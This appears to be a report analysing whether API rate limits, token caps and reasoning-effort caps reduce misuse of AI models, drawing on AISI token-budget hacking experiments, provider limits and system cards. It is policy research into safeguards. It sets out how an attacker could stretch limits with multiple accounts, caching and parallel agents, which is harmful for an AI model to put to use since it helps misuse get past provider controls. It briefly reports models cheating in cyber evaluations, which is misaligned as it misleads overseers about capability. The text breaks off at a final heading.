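# Inference rate limits and reasoning-effort caps as misuse mitigations

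## Rate limits, token caps and reasoning settings: what they restrict

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI run their strongest AI models on servers they control. Users reach the models through an app or an API (application programming interface, which lets one piece of software call another). Because every request passes through these servers, the company can count requests, slow them, cut them off, or decide how much reasoning the model does on each one. It does this with rate limits, token caps and reasoning-effort caps. Providers introduced these limits mostly for commercial and engineering reasons, but they might also reduce misuse, because someone who wants a model's help with a cyberattack, or who wants to copy the model, gets only as much output as the limits allow. Whether a limit reduces misuse enough to matter depends on which quantity it restricts.

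Providers measure use in tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Input tokens make up the request, and output tokens make up the answer. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which uses tokens even when the user never sees it. Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model, and it is usually measured in tokens. It matters for misuse because using more of it can make a model more capable after training ends. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, describes repeated attempts and longer reasoning as sources of extra capability. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has found the same in experiments with token budgets.

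A rate limit caps the number of requests or tokens one account or organisation can use per minute, hour or day. Anthropic's assistant Claude, for example, has a five-hour limit for subscribers. The period starts with the first message, and anyone who uses up the allowance early has to wait until the five hours are over. Most paid plans also have a weekly limit.

A token cap limits the total tokens that one response, one task or one billing period may use. An everyday example is the limit on the length of a chat. On paid Claude plans, the newest models can hold up to a million tokens of conversation. Past that point, the user starts a new chat or the app summarises the earlier messages and continues.

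Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. A provider caps effort by withholding the higher settings from some or all users. ChatGPT's settings run from Instant up to Extra High and Pro, and a customer's plan determines which ones they can use. OpenAI also limits the number of Pro messages, to 15 a month in its Business Standard plan and 50 a week in Business Premium.

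### Why providers set limits

OpenAI's *Rate limits* gives three reasons for limiting API use: protecting against abuse, giving all customers fair access, and controlling server load. It uses "abuse" in a narrow sense, giving the example of a malicious actor who floods the API with requests to overload it. A limit that stops this kind of attack won't necessarily affect a customer who sends a modest number of requests and misuses the answers.

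Anthropic's stated aims in *Rate limits* are similar: to prevent abuse "while minimizing impact on common customer usage patterns", reduce accidental overspending and share capacity fairly. The Evaluation tier, where new organisations may start, is closer to a security measure. Its limits are below the standard ones, and Anthropic describes this as part of how it prevents fraud and abuse. The limits rise automatically as the organisation builds up a history of use.

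The closest thing to a misuse policy in either company's documentation is OpenAI's advice to developers who build products on its API. To protect against automated, high-volume misuse, OpenAI tells them to set a daily, weekly or monthly usage limit for each of their own users, and to consider a hard cap or manual review for anyone who exceeds it.

Rate limits have an even smaller place in the AI industry's own account of its safeguards. In *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes what its members do about severe risks such as weapons development and attacks on critical infrastructure. The report covers training models to refuse, classifiers that detect harmful requests, and controls on who gets access, but it mentions rate limits only twice. It first lists them as part of sandboxing, where the developer restricts what the model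 can reach while it works. Sandboxing is meant to contain a misbehaving model, and misuse by the user is a secondary concern at most. The second mention is in a discussion of testing, where many developers give the teams that attack their safeguards at least as much freedom as they expect real adversaries to have, including raised rate limits, so that the resulting risk estimates err on the cautious side.

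That second practice implies that developers think a rate limit slows an attacker somewhat but would rather not rely on it when they estimate risk. Ansari is more hopeful and treats rate limiting as a governance tool in its own right, since a provider can change how much inference a customer can run by changing a quota, without any new infrastructure. Ansari gives rate limiting the top readiness rating, "currently deployable", which means only that providers already have the necessary systems in production. A separate analysis rates quotas against different adversaries.

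### Published figures

Ansari's figures for Anthropic come from provider pages saved on 22 May 2026. The lowest paid tier then allowed 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute, and the top standard tier allowed 4,000 requests and up to 10 million input tokens a minute. A customer who ran at the limit all day could send 43.2 million input tokens on the lowest tier and up to 14.4 billion on the top standard tier.

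Anthropic has replaced those tiers with Start, Build and Scale, plus a Custom tier for customers who negotiate their own terms. OpenAI's paid tiers are Build, Launch and Grow. It publishes one tokens-per-minute figure, while Anthropic sets separate limits for input and output. The table gives the lowest and highest standard tiers for each company, with the May figures for comparison. Fable 5.2 and Astra are the two companies' flagship models, and Opus 5.5 is the model Anthropic recommends for most everyday work.

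| Tier and model | Tokens per minute | Tokens per day at that rate | Monthly spending cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Tier 1 (May 2026) | 30,000 input | 43.2 million | – |
| Anthropic Tier 4 (May 2026) | 10 million input | 14.4 billion | – |
| Anthropic Start, Fable 5.2 | 500,000 input | 720 million | $500 |
| Anthropic Start, Opus 5.5 | 2 million input | 2.88 billion | $500 |
| Anthropic Scale, Fable 5.2 | 4 million input | 5.76 billion | $200,000 |
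| Anthropic Scale, Opus 5.5 | 10 million input | 14.4 billion | $200,000 |
| OpenAI Build, Astra | 1 million | 1.44 billion | $500 |
| OpenAI Grow, Astra | 40 million | 57.6 billion | $200,000 |

A Start customer using Opus 5.5 may send about 67 times as many input tokens a minute as Ansari's lowest tier allowed half a year earlier. The comparison slightly overstates the rise in the lowest limit, because there is now an Evaluation tier below Start.

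These totals exclude output, which has a separate limit on Anthropic's API. For Fable 5.2 on the Start tier, that limit is 100,000 tokens a minute, or 144 million a day. More important, for most models Anthropic does not count cached input towards the rate limit. Cached input is material a customer sends repeatedly, such as a long document or the history of a conversation, which the provider stores in processed form and reuses. In Anthropic's example, a customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute who draws 80 per cent of input from the cache can process 10 million a minute. At that share, the two daily totals from May become 216 million and 72 billion. Long automated jobs stand to gain most, because they resend their own history at every step. Batch requests, which customers submit in bulk for later processing, also have separate limits.

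The monthly spending cap is much tighter than the rate limit, at least on the lowest tier. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. A Start customer who ran it at the full permitted rate, without caching, would spend $4 a minute on input and another $4 on output, and would hit the $500 cap in just over an hour. After that, the API refuses requests until the next month unless the customer moves up a tier. On the Scale tier, reaching the cap would take about 52 hours. No Start customer can therefore reach the table's 720 million tokens a day with this model.

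The protection this gives depends on how hard it is to reach a higher tier. OpenAI promotes organisations automatically, and one that has bought $500 of credit in total qualifies for the Grow tier, which has a usage limit of $200,000 a month. Anthropic also promotes organisations automatically, based on usage history and account standing, and its *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API* invites customers to request higher limits once they use at least half of their current ones. These rules are sensible for a business that wants its customers to grow, but they do not distinguish a growing customer from a patient attacker with money.

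### Speed, volume, length and quality

The term "usage limits" covers restrictions on the speed of use, its total volume, the length of a single task, and the quality of each answer. A user restricted in one of these ways may be unrestricted in the others.

Per-minute limits restrict speed. Spending caps and weekly allowances restrict volume, but only within the month or week. Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans* explains that a paying user who reaches a plan's limit can keep working by switching to standard API prices, so the limit changes the price of further use rather than stopping it. The user chooses a monthly spending limit for this use and may set it to unlimited.

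Token caps limit the length of a single response or conversation. Developers who call Claude through the API set a maximum number of output tokens, including reasoning, that the model cannot exceed. For Sonnet 5.5, a mid-range model, the highest maximum they can set is 128,000. Such a cap can stop a task that must be completed in a single response, but it does little against work that can be split up, because each new request gets a fresh allowance.

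Effort settings affect the quality of a model's output, but they don't strictly limit its reasoning. Anthropic's *Effort* describes five levels, from low to max, and calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort the model still reasons about a sufficiently hard problem, only less than it would at a higher level. Anthropic advises that Fable 5.2 achieves most of the gain in capability by "high", the third level, and that max costs more than the level below it, often for only a small gain. If that holds for harmful tasks as well, a cap that removed the top two levels would take little capability away from an attacker. A cap that took away much more would have to restrict the settings that ordinary customers use by default. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's API currently imposes such a cap. Customers can choose any of the five levels for Fable 5.2, and OpenAI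 lets them choose from settings that range, depending on the model, from none to max.

Higher reasoning effort uses more tokens, so a subscriber with a fixed weekly allowance can have many quick answers or fewer careful ones. OpenAI does not state the allowance for Work and Codex, its products for longer tasks and programming, as a number of messages because how far it goes depends on the model, the task and the settings. A volume cap can therefore limit quality indirectly, but only for someone close to using it up.

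### The ceiling, and when a limit binds

For the total that a malicious user can extract from a provider there is a simple upper bound:

total tokens ≤ number of accounts × tokens per day per account × days each account survives

An account lasts until the provider detects the misuse and closes it, or the user gives up. If the accounts differ, the bound is the sum of each account's rate times its lifetime. One account at Ansari's lowest tier, used at its full rate limit for 30 days, could send about 1.3 billion input tokens before caching, and ten could send about 13 billion.

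The rate limit controls only the middle term. A provider that halves the rate gains nothing against a user who doubles the number of accounts, or whose accounts last twice as long. The number of accounts depends on identity verification, which ties each account to a real person or organisation. In its discussion of access to models with relaxed safeguards, the Frontier Model Forum mentions such checks as a way to make it hard for malicious actors to open multiple accounts. How long accounts last depends on monitoring. Anthropic and OpenAI both apply their API limits to an organisation as a whole, so the first term is a count of organisations and does not directly show how many people are behind them.

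A spending cap lowers the bound by limiting each account to the tokens the cap will buy. On the Start tier, the $500 monthly cap buys at most 12.5 million output tokens from Fable 5.2, while the rate limit alone would allow 4.3 billion in 30 days, more than 300 times as many. As with the rate limit, the total allowed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

The bound treats all tokens alike, which is its main weakness as a measure of harm. Someone who needs one correct answer to a technical question may need a few thousand tokens, while someone who wants to train a rival model on the answers may need billions. The same limit can therefore severely hinder the second person without affecting the first.

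A limit is binding when the user would otherwise exceed it. Ansari's lowest figure, 30,000 input tokens a minute, is about 22,500 words, far more than anyone can type, so only automated use runs into limits of that size. Anthropic wants to leave common usage patterns alone, so its limits will almost inevitably also allow misuse that resembles ordinary use in volume.

A rate limit delays users who reach it. Anthropic's API refills each customer's capacity continuously, up to the maximum, so a refused request can usually go through moments later. A job of a billion input tokens takes 23 days at 30,000 tokens a minute and 100 minutes at 10 million a minute, and it finishes either way if the user can pay and nobody intervenes. A user with a deadline will miss it if the job is larger than accounts × rate × time remaining. Without a deadline, the rate limit doesn't cap total use for as long as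 the account stays open, and its value as a safeguard is the extra days it gives the provider to notice the misuse.

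## The UK AI Security Institute's token-budget experiments

How much a token cap hinders an attacker depends on how many tokens the attack takes. The fullest measurements for cyberattacks come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which spent much of 2026 testing how models' success at hacking changes with the number of tokens they may use. AISI wanted to find out whether its own tests stopped models too early, but the results also show how much a provider's cap would reduce an attacker's success, because a run that stops at a tester's budget would also stop at a provider's cap of the same size.

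The institute tests models as agents, which repeatedly run a command, read the result and choose the next step. An agent receives the history of the task again at each step, so the token count can reach the millions even when the agent has written only a small fraction of those tokens.

### Success rates at larger budgets

Until late 2025, giving models more tokens in tests mostly added cost, because on long runs they tended to lose track of what they had done or fail to recover from a mistake. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes how this changed with the models released around November 2025.

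AISI ran the experiment with Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models. Each organisation tested older and newer models on a subset of its own private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or steps of the agent's loop. Both used compaction, which condenses the earlier history of a task so that the agent can keep working when the full record no longer fits in its context window.

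Success rates rose throughout the range, and more steeply for the newer models, which could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow. About 8 per cent of the institute's tasks fell only when the budget went from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average success rate followed a simple rule:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens per attempt)

Here b is the gain from each doubling of the budget, which is about the same from 1 million to 2 million tokens as from 20 million to 40 million. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent at 50 million. That increase in budget is 4.6 doublings, each worth about 5.4 percentage points. Halving an attacker's budget would therefore lower the success rate by only about 5 points, and cutting it to a tenth would lower it by about 18. A cap has to be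 far below what the attacker would otherwise use to reduce the average success rate much.

The runs were also affordable. With the 50-million-token limit, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Irregular's average costs ranged from under $1 for easy challenges to $20 for most hard ones, with a few approaching $100.

A single cheap run is of little use if it nearly always fails, so Irregular proposes a different measure:

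cost per success = total cost of all attempts ÷ number of successes

At very small budgets this figure is high, because hardly any attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. Both organisations found this shape on their difficult tasks. The curve can serve as a rough test for a cap. A cap above the lowest point adds no expense for an attacker who already uses the most economical budget, while a cap well below it makes each success more expensive.

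AISI says its samples were large enough to show the trend but too small to estimate the true success rates precisely, and it could not fully separate the models' contribution from that of the software around them. In July 2026, AISI also announced that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so some of the recorded successes may have relied partly on shortcuts.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

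An average over many tasks hides which ones a cap would remove. AISI's *More compute, more capability* fills this in by comparing token use with the time a skilled human would need. For each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, the latter from the research non-profit METR, it took the smallest number of tokens with which any tested model had succeeded. The results fit a power law:

tokens needed ≈ c × (human time)^α, with α between about 0.7 and 1.0

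The constant c sets the scale. If a task takes a person twice as long, it needs twice as many tokens when α is 1.0 and about 1.6 times as many when α is 0.7. AISI estimates that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions and a week's takes billions. These figures are orders of magnitude at best, since even with α at 1.0, a rate of 5,000 tokens for a one-minute task would imply only 300,000 for an hour's work. The data also scatter widely around the trend. Still, the trend appears even among the successful runs that used the fewest tokens, so the tokens seem to reflect work that the task requires and not just waste.

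A cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. The clearest example is "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines that an attacker takes over in 32 steps. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to do this. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

The first model to complete it was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 a month later. By the summer, four publicly released closed models had completed it, the best in 7 of 10 attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). All these tests allowed 100 million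 tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit. A cap of 10 million tokens per attempt would have prevented every completion.

The range is easier to attack than a real network. The attacker starts with access, and the designers built in a workable route. Nobody monitors the network, it has no defensive tools, and the agent is not penalized for triggering alerts. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. AISI says it cannot tell from these results whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. An agent would probably need more tokens against a defended network, so the same cap might stop it at an earlier stage of the attack, but the experiments don't show how many more tokens it would need.

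The institute also measures ability by time horizon, which is how long a task would take a human if a model can complete it 80 per cent of the time. AISI puts the horizon of current frontier models on hacking tasks at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model went from about 40 minutes to 4 hours over the same range. A separate study by Lyptus Research found a similar effect using a 50 per cent success rate. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million.

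These gains are large, but smaller than the power law alone predicts. Using twenty times as many tokens made the horizon seven times longer, whereas an exponent of 1.0 or less implies at least twenty times longer. This is probably because the power law describes the minimum number of tokens a task requires, while the horizon also depends on reliability, and longer tasks leave more room for mistakes that extra tokens can't fix. The 14-hour figure is also less certain than the 2-hour one. In May, the longest task in the institute's collection took an expert 12 hours, so 14 hours is an extrapolation unless the institute has since added longer tasks.

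### Mathematics, medicine and software

Hacking could reward persistence more than most work does. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of them at the institute, tested this in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) by running the same experiment on other kinds of work. They gave problems from five public benchmarks to six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each model had ten attempts at each problem and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half the attempts, the model was told whether each answer was right, and in the other half only that the answer had been saved. An attempt ended early if the model kept submitting essentially the same answer.

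The table shows McFadyen and colleagues' results. "Gain" is the average increase in score from raising the token budget from its usual level to the test level. Published tests of the two software benchmarks use a range of budgets, so the table treats the top of that range as the usual level. The last two columns compare success rates when the whole test budget goes to one long attempt and when it is divided among ten short ones.

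| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Test budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | One long attempt | Ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
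| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

HealthBench was the exception. All six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens, and a budget more than 600 times larger barely raised their scores. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the answers may depend on knowledge the models either have or lack, though the scoring or the test software could also be responsible. If knowledge is the explanation, a token cap would affect similar harmful requests only if it were set below the length of an ordinary long conversation.

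The small gains on software should be interpreted differently, because the usual token budgets there are already large. AISI found that performance on the same two benchmarks rose by about 25 per cent between 1 million and 10 million tokens. A 1-million-token cap would therefore reduce performance, while a 16-million-token cap would have little effect. The FrontierMath result is less certain, since it is based on 12 problems and varied widely between models.

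Larger token budgets improved performance more consistently on hacking than on most of the other tasks. McFadyen and colleagues reanalysed the institute's earlier results and found that all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on a set of 71 hacking tasks. They think extra tokens help more when a task lets the model search, check its work and correct it. Hacking tasks allow this because the agent can see whether its attack on a test system worked.

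The experiments with repeated answers support this. Allowing more than one answer raised success on every benchmark, with gains ranging from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether it was right and 9.3 when it didn't. HealthBench also gained 14.2 points, but its scoring overstates the models' performance because it counts the best answer in each attempt. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks, and they fell most on HealthBench. Someone who cannot recognise the best of several medical answers would benefit much less from them.

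Many attempts failed with tokens left over. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, at least 92 per cent of the unsuccessful attempts ended because the model was repeating itself, and stopping an agent at that point takes nothing away from its user. TerminalBench was the only benchmark where a substantial share of the unsuccessful attempts, more than a third, ran out of tokens.

The table's last two columns help show which kind of cap would work. Serial scaling puts more tokens into one attempt, while parallel scaling spreads them over several independent attempts. A cap on the length of each attempt blocks serial scaling but not parallel scaling, while a cap on an account's total use restricts both. On HealthBench, where a model can answer each question in one go, ten short attempts beat one long attempt once the total budget exceeded about 23,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, short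 attempts did better only at total budgets of 23 million tokens or more, because each attempt needs enough tokens to make progress. A length cap would therefore hinder long projects most and question-answering very little.

This may become more true with time. On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from splitting the budget, and on FrontierMath the three newest did slightly worse with ten attempts than with one. The comparison did not include hacking tasks, so the result may not carry over to them. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) also found the opposite pattern on open-ended tasks, where quality matters and there may be no single correct answer. Long runs improved quickly at first, then slowed, and eventually did worse than separate attempts with the same number of tokens. On such tasks, a length cap set beyond that point would not worsen the user's results.

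### Comparing task budgets with rate limits

Most published API limits restrict tokens per minute, but none of these experiments did. The simplest way to compare the two is to divide a task's token budget by the permitted rate. The table uses the 30,000 tokens a minute that Anthropic allowed on its lowest paid tier in May 2026, and the rates it now allows for Fable 5.2 on its lowest standard tier (500,000) and for Opus 5.5 on its highest (10 million).

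| Task budget | At 30,000 a minute | At 500,000 a minute | At 10 million a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million tokens | 83 minutes | 5 minutes | 15 seconds |
| 30 million | 17 hours | 1 hour | 3 minutes |
| 50 million | 28 hours | 1 hour 40 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 100 million | 56 hours | 3 hours 20 minutes | 10 minutes |

At the old lowest rate, using the smallest token budget that completed "The Last Ones" would take about 17 hours, slightly less than the 20 hours the institute expects a human expert to need. An attacker could easily tolerate that delay, and at the highest rate there would be no meaningful delay.

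Even the 17-hour figure is too long, because the institute's budgets include all input, output and reasoning tokens, while Anthropic's input limit excludes cached input. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026), a study of agents' energy use, measured 60 tasks and found that 99.1 per cent of the tokens were input and that 94.6 per cent of the input came from the cache. If a 50-million-token hacking run had the same mix, only about 2.7 million tokens would count towards the input limit. At 30,000 tokens a minute, the run would take 89 minutes instead of 28 hours, and at 500,000 a minute it would take just over 5 minutes.

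By then the model's own speed is the tighter limit. The same run would include 450,000 output tokens. At 100 tokens a second, the rate that *cua-speedrun* (2026) assumes for all the agents it compares, writing them takes 75 minutes, and running the commands takes more time. The mix of tokens in the institute's runs may well be different, and hacking agents may reason more than average, but more output would take even longer to write. If 5 per cent of the tokens were output, the model would need about 7 hours to write them. The old output limit was also looser than the model's speed. Morph's *Claude rate limits*, a guide from a software vendor, gives it as 10,000 tokens a minute for Claude Sonnet 4, while a model writing 100 tokens a second produces only 6,000 a minute.

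A rate limit therefore matters mainly to someone who runs many agents at once. On the same assumptions, one account on the lowest standard tier could run about 14 Fable 5.2 agents simultaneously before reaching its input limit. Anthropic also limits how quickly an organisation's use can grow, but this ramp limit rises each minute as use increases, until it reaches the ordinary rate limit.

The monthly spending cap is tighter here too. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so the lowest tier's $500 would pay for five runs. That limit would frustrate someone who wants to attack hundreds of targets, but it would do little to protect any single target. If a model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts at the same price, and the attempts were independent, five runs would give a 99 per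 cent chance of at least one success. At double the price, $500 would pay for two runs, and the chance would still be 84 per cent.

### Which caps would bind

To prevent long cyberattacks, a provider would have to limit the total tokens available for an attack. On the institute's figures, a limit of 10 million tokens per attempt would block about 8 per cent of its narrower hacking tasks and all of "The Last Ones". A limit of 2.5 million would reduce the longest task that a frontier model can reliably complete from most of two working days to a morning.

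Providers can't easily impose a per-task limit like this, however. The institute can stop an agent at 2.5 million tokens because it runs the agent and knows where the task begins and ends. A provider sees only a series of requests, so in practice it would have to cap the account's total use over a day or a month. Under a cap of 2.5 million tokens a day, a 30-million-token attack would take 12 days.

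Such a cap would also restrict many ordinary customers. One programming task in *AgentDecarbonizer* used 8.4 million tokens, more than three times that daily allowance. A developer who completed four such tasks in a day would use more than the smallest successful budget for "The Last Ones".

Any fixed cap also weakens as models improve, partly because newer models need fewer tokens to do the same task. On hacking tasks, McFadyen and colleagues estimate that the number of output tokens needed for a solution fell to about 25 per cent of its earlier level between April 2025 and April 2026. That estimate uses whichever tasks each model could solve, so the set of tasks differs between models. On the 27 tasks that every model solved, which is a fairer comparison, the number fell to about 40 per cent. The decline was smaller for software tasks, and there was none for Humanity's Last Exam. If total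 tokens fell by the same proportion as output tokens, a provider would have to cut its cap by 60 to 75 per cent in a year to keep blocking the same attack.

The larger change is in what models can do with a given budget. The institute limits its long-running tests to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the length of hacking task that the best models could complete under that limit doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. At that rate, an attacker under a fixed cap could complete tasks nearly six times as long after a year. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens. A cap may therefore take away a growing share of what a model could do and still leave the attacker able to do more than before.

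Six of the institute's narrower tasks take a human expert eight hours or more. AISI reports that, within the 2.5-million-token limit, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. A cap of 2.5 million tokens would therefore not have stopped Mythos Preview from completing any of the six. These results are hard to reconcile with a frontier horizon of only 2 hours at that budget, unless the 2-hour figure comes from a trend across several models that lags behind the newest.

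## Muse Spark Contemplating and other extended-reasoning modes

An effort cap would lower risk only if the strongest reasoning setting makes a model noticeably more dangerous, and Meta has tested this directly.

In June 2026, Meta added a mode called Contemplating to its Muse Spark model. In this mode, the model reasons for longer and several agents work on a problem together. Contemplating runs only in the Meta AI chat interface, where it has no access to users' tools and users cannot adjust how much it reasons. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) compares the mode with ordinary Muse Spark.

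### Scores with and without Contemplating

Meta used seven multiple-choice tests of knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. Three cover practical laboratory problems in molecular biology, virology and work with human pathogens. Another three, from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), cover biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The seventh, ProtocolQA, tests the model's ability to find errors in laboratory procedures.

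| Test | Muse Spark (%) | Contemplating (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 54.4 | 52.0 | −2.4 |
| Virology | 49.7 | 51.9 | +2.2 |
| Human pathogens | 55.7 | 60.9 | +5.2 |
| WMDP biology | 88.4 | 90.3 | +1.9 |
| WMDP chemistry | 85.6 | 87.2 | +1.6 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 89.8 | 91.1 | +1.3 |
| ProtocolQA | 87.3 | 93.7 | +6.4 |

The average gain is 2.3 points. Meta describes the improvement in biology and chemistry as consistent, although the molecular biology score fell. Some of the gains are tiny, such as the 1.6 points on the chemistry test, which is six or seven questions out of 408.

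The WMDP tests left little room for a large gain, because Muse Spark already scored between 86 and 90 per cent without Contemplating mode. Experts scored about 60 per cent on a subset of the biology and chemistry questions. ProtocolQA also left little room for improvement, but the error rate halved, from 12.7 to 6.3 per cent. The ProtocolQA score counts only the questions the model answered, so some of the gain could come from skipping more of the hard ones.

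The choice of model made a bigger difference than the mode. Llama 4 Maverick, an older Meta model, scored 26.1 per cent on virology, about 24 points below Muse Spark, while Contemplating added 2.2 points. On human pathogens, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 both scored higher than Muse Spark with Contemplating on. If Meta had withheld the mode, a user could have found at least as much of this knowledge in a competitor's model, provided its safeguards didn't block the questions.

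For cybersecurity, Meta relied mainly on the knowledge test because the chat product lacks the tools an agent needs to attack a system. To see what would happen if users could supply those tools, it also ran a small experiment on some of its hardest capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent breaks into a test system to retrieve a hidden string. Meta compared repeated independent attempts by ordinary Muse Spark with a parallel setup similar to Contemplating, at several budgets from $10 to $500 per challenge. The independent attempts succeeded more often at every budget.

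Meta reports which approach did better but not the success rates. Still, the result suggests that withholding Contemplating would not hinder an attacker who can pay for repeated attempts. A likely reason is that finding the hidden string confirms that an attempt succeeded, so having agents compare and combine answers adds little.

### Why Meta kept the same safeguards

Meta could not rule out that ordinary Muse Spark, without safeguards, posed a "high risk" in chemistry and biology, meaning it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe. Meta therefore already had safeguards for a high-risk model, including refusals, measures against persistent malicious use, and monitoring of users' activity over time. It judged that Contemplating improved existing abilities without creating a new kind of risk, and that the refusals still worked well enough. With the safeguards in place, it rated the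 remaining risk "moderate or lower", the same as before Contemplating.

Meta judged Muse Spark's cybersecurity capabilities to be well below its level of concern. The model solved 65.4 per cent of the 40 hacking challenges in Cybench on the first attempt, compared with 93.0 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a subset of 37.

Because this reasoning depends on broad risk categories, a mode can make a model more capable without triggering new safeguards, as long as the model stays in the same category.

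OpenAI had done less testing of a similar mode a year earlier. GPT-5's "thinking-pro" setting gave its reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, extra parallel computation. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI did not rerun its safety evaluations with this setting because it considered gpt-5-thinking's results "strong proxies".

Meta's results suggest that this was a reasonable approximation, since most of its scores moved by only a few points. OpenAI was already treating gpt-5-thinking as High capability in biology and chemistry, so a small improvement would probably not have changed the safeguards. The approximation is riskier when a model scores just below a threshold. In September 2026, GPT-6 Sol, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, scored 79.2 per cent on a biology test with a threshold of 80. One more point would have put it above the threshold,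 although OpenAI was treating it as High capability anyway.

### Effort levels in later system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) provides the strongest evidence on reasoning effort and hacking ability. Astra, released in September, was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level in cybersecurity. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The table compares Astra with two cheaper models from the same family on tests involving JavaScript engines, the software that runs programs inside web browsers.

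| Test | GPT-6 Astra (%) | GPT-6 Sol (%) | GPT-6 Luna (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: exploiting known flaws | 100 | 81.7 | 43.4 |
| Internal version with recent flaws | 31.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| SEC-Bench Pro: finding flaws | 85.4 | 66.3 | 34.2 |

On ExploitBench, Astra scored 100 per cent at the lowest effort OpenAI tested, while Sol and Luna were run at maximum effort. Restricting users to low effort would therefore not have reduced the score they could reach on this test, but restricting them to a smaller model would have.

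OpenAI suspects that the perfect score is inflated because Astra may have learned about the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed with the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that. The version with recent flaws avoids this problem. Astra scored 31.5 per cent on it, so more reasoning effort could still raise the score considerably.

Results for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, suggest that it does. On SEC-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol scored about the same when they used similar numbers of output tokens. But GPT-5.6 Sol could use many more tokens, and its best score was 79.1 per cent, almost 13 points above GPT-6 Sol's. On ExploitGym, where models turn known flaws into working attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved at most 30.3 per cent and GPT-6 Sol at most 22.1 per cent, even though GPT-6 Sol did better at equal token counts. Capping GPT-5.6 Sol at GPT-6 Sol's token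 use would have lowered its ExploitGym score by at least 8 points.

In OpenAI's most demanding tests, its experts gave Astra "Ultra" effort and up to 64 subagents, then told it to attack a widely used browser and an operating system without human guidance. Astra found new flaws in both. After 29 hours, it broke into a version of the browser that lacked some protections, then adapted the attack to the official release in another 12. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours. OpenAI does not say whether Astra would have succeeded at lower effort, which a provider would need to know before using an effort cap against this kind of attack.

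More effort can also make results worse. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, at "high" effort, two levels below the maximum.

Neither Meta nor OpenAI lists an effort cap among its published safeguards against misuse. OpenAI makes Astra refuse more requests from accounts it considers high-risk, but does not describe reducing the model's reasoning for them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow the company to offer Fable 5.2 to everyone. There appears to be no public example of a provider restricting effort specifically to prevent misuse. An undisclosed one could exist, since Meta deliberately keeps some of its safeguards secret.

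### Making up for lower effort

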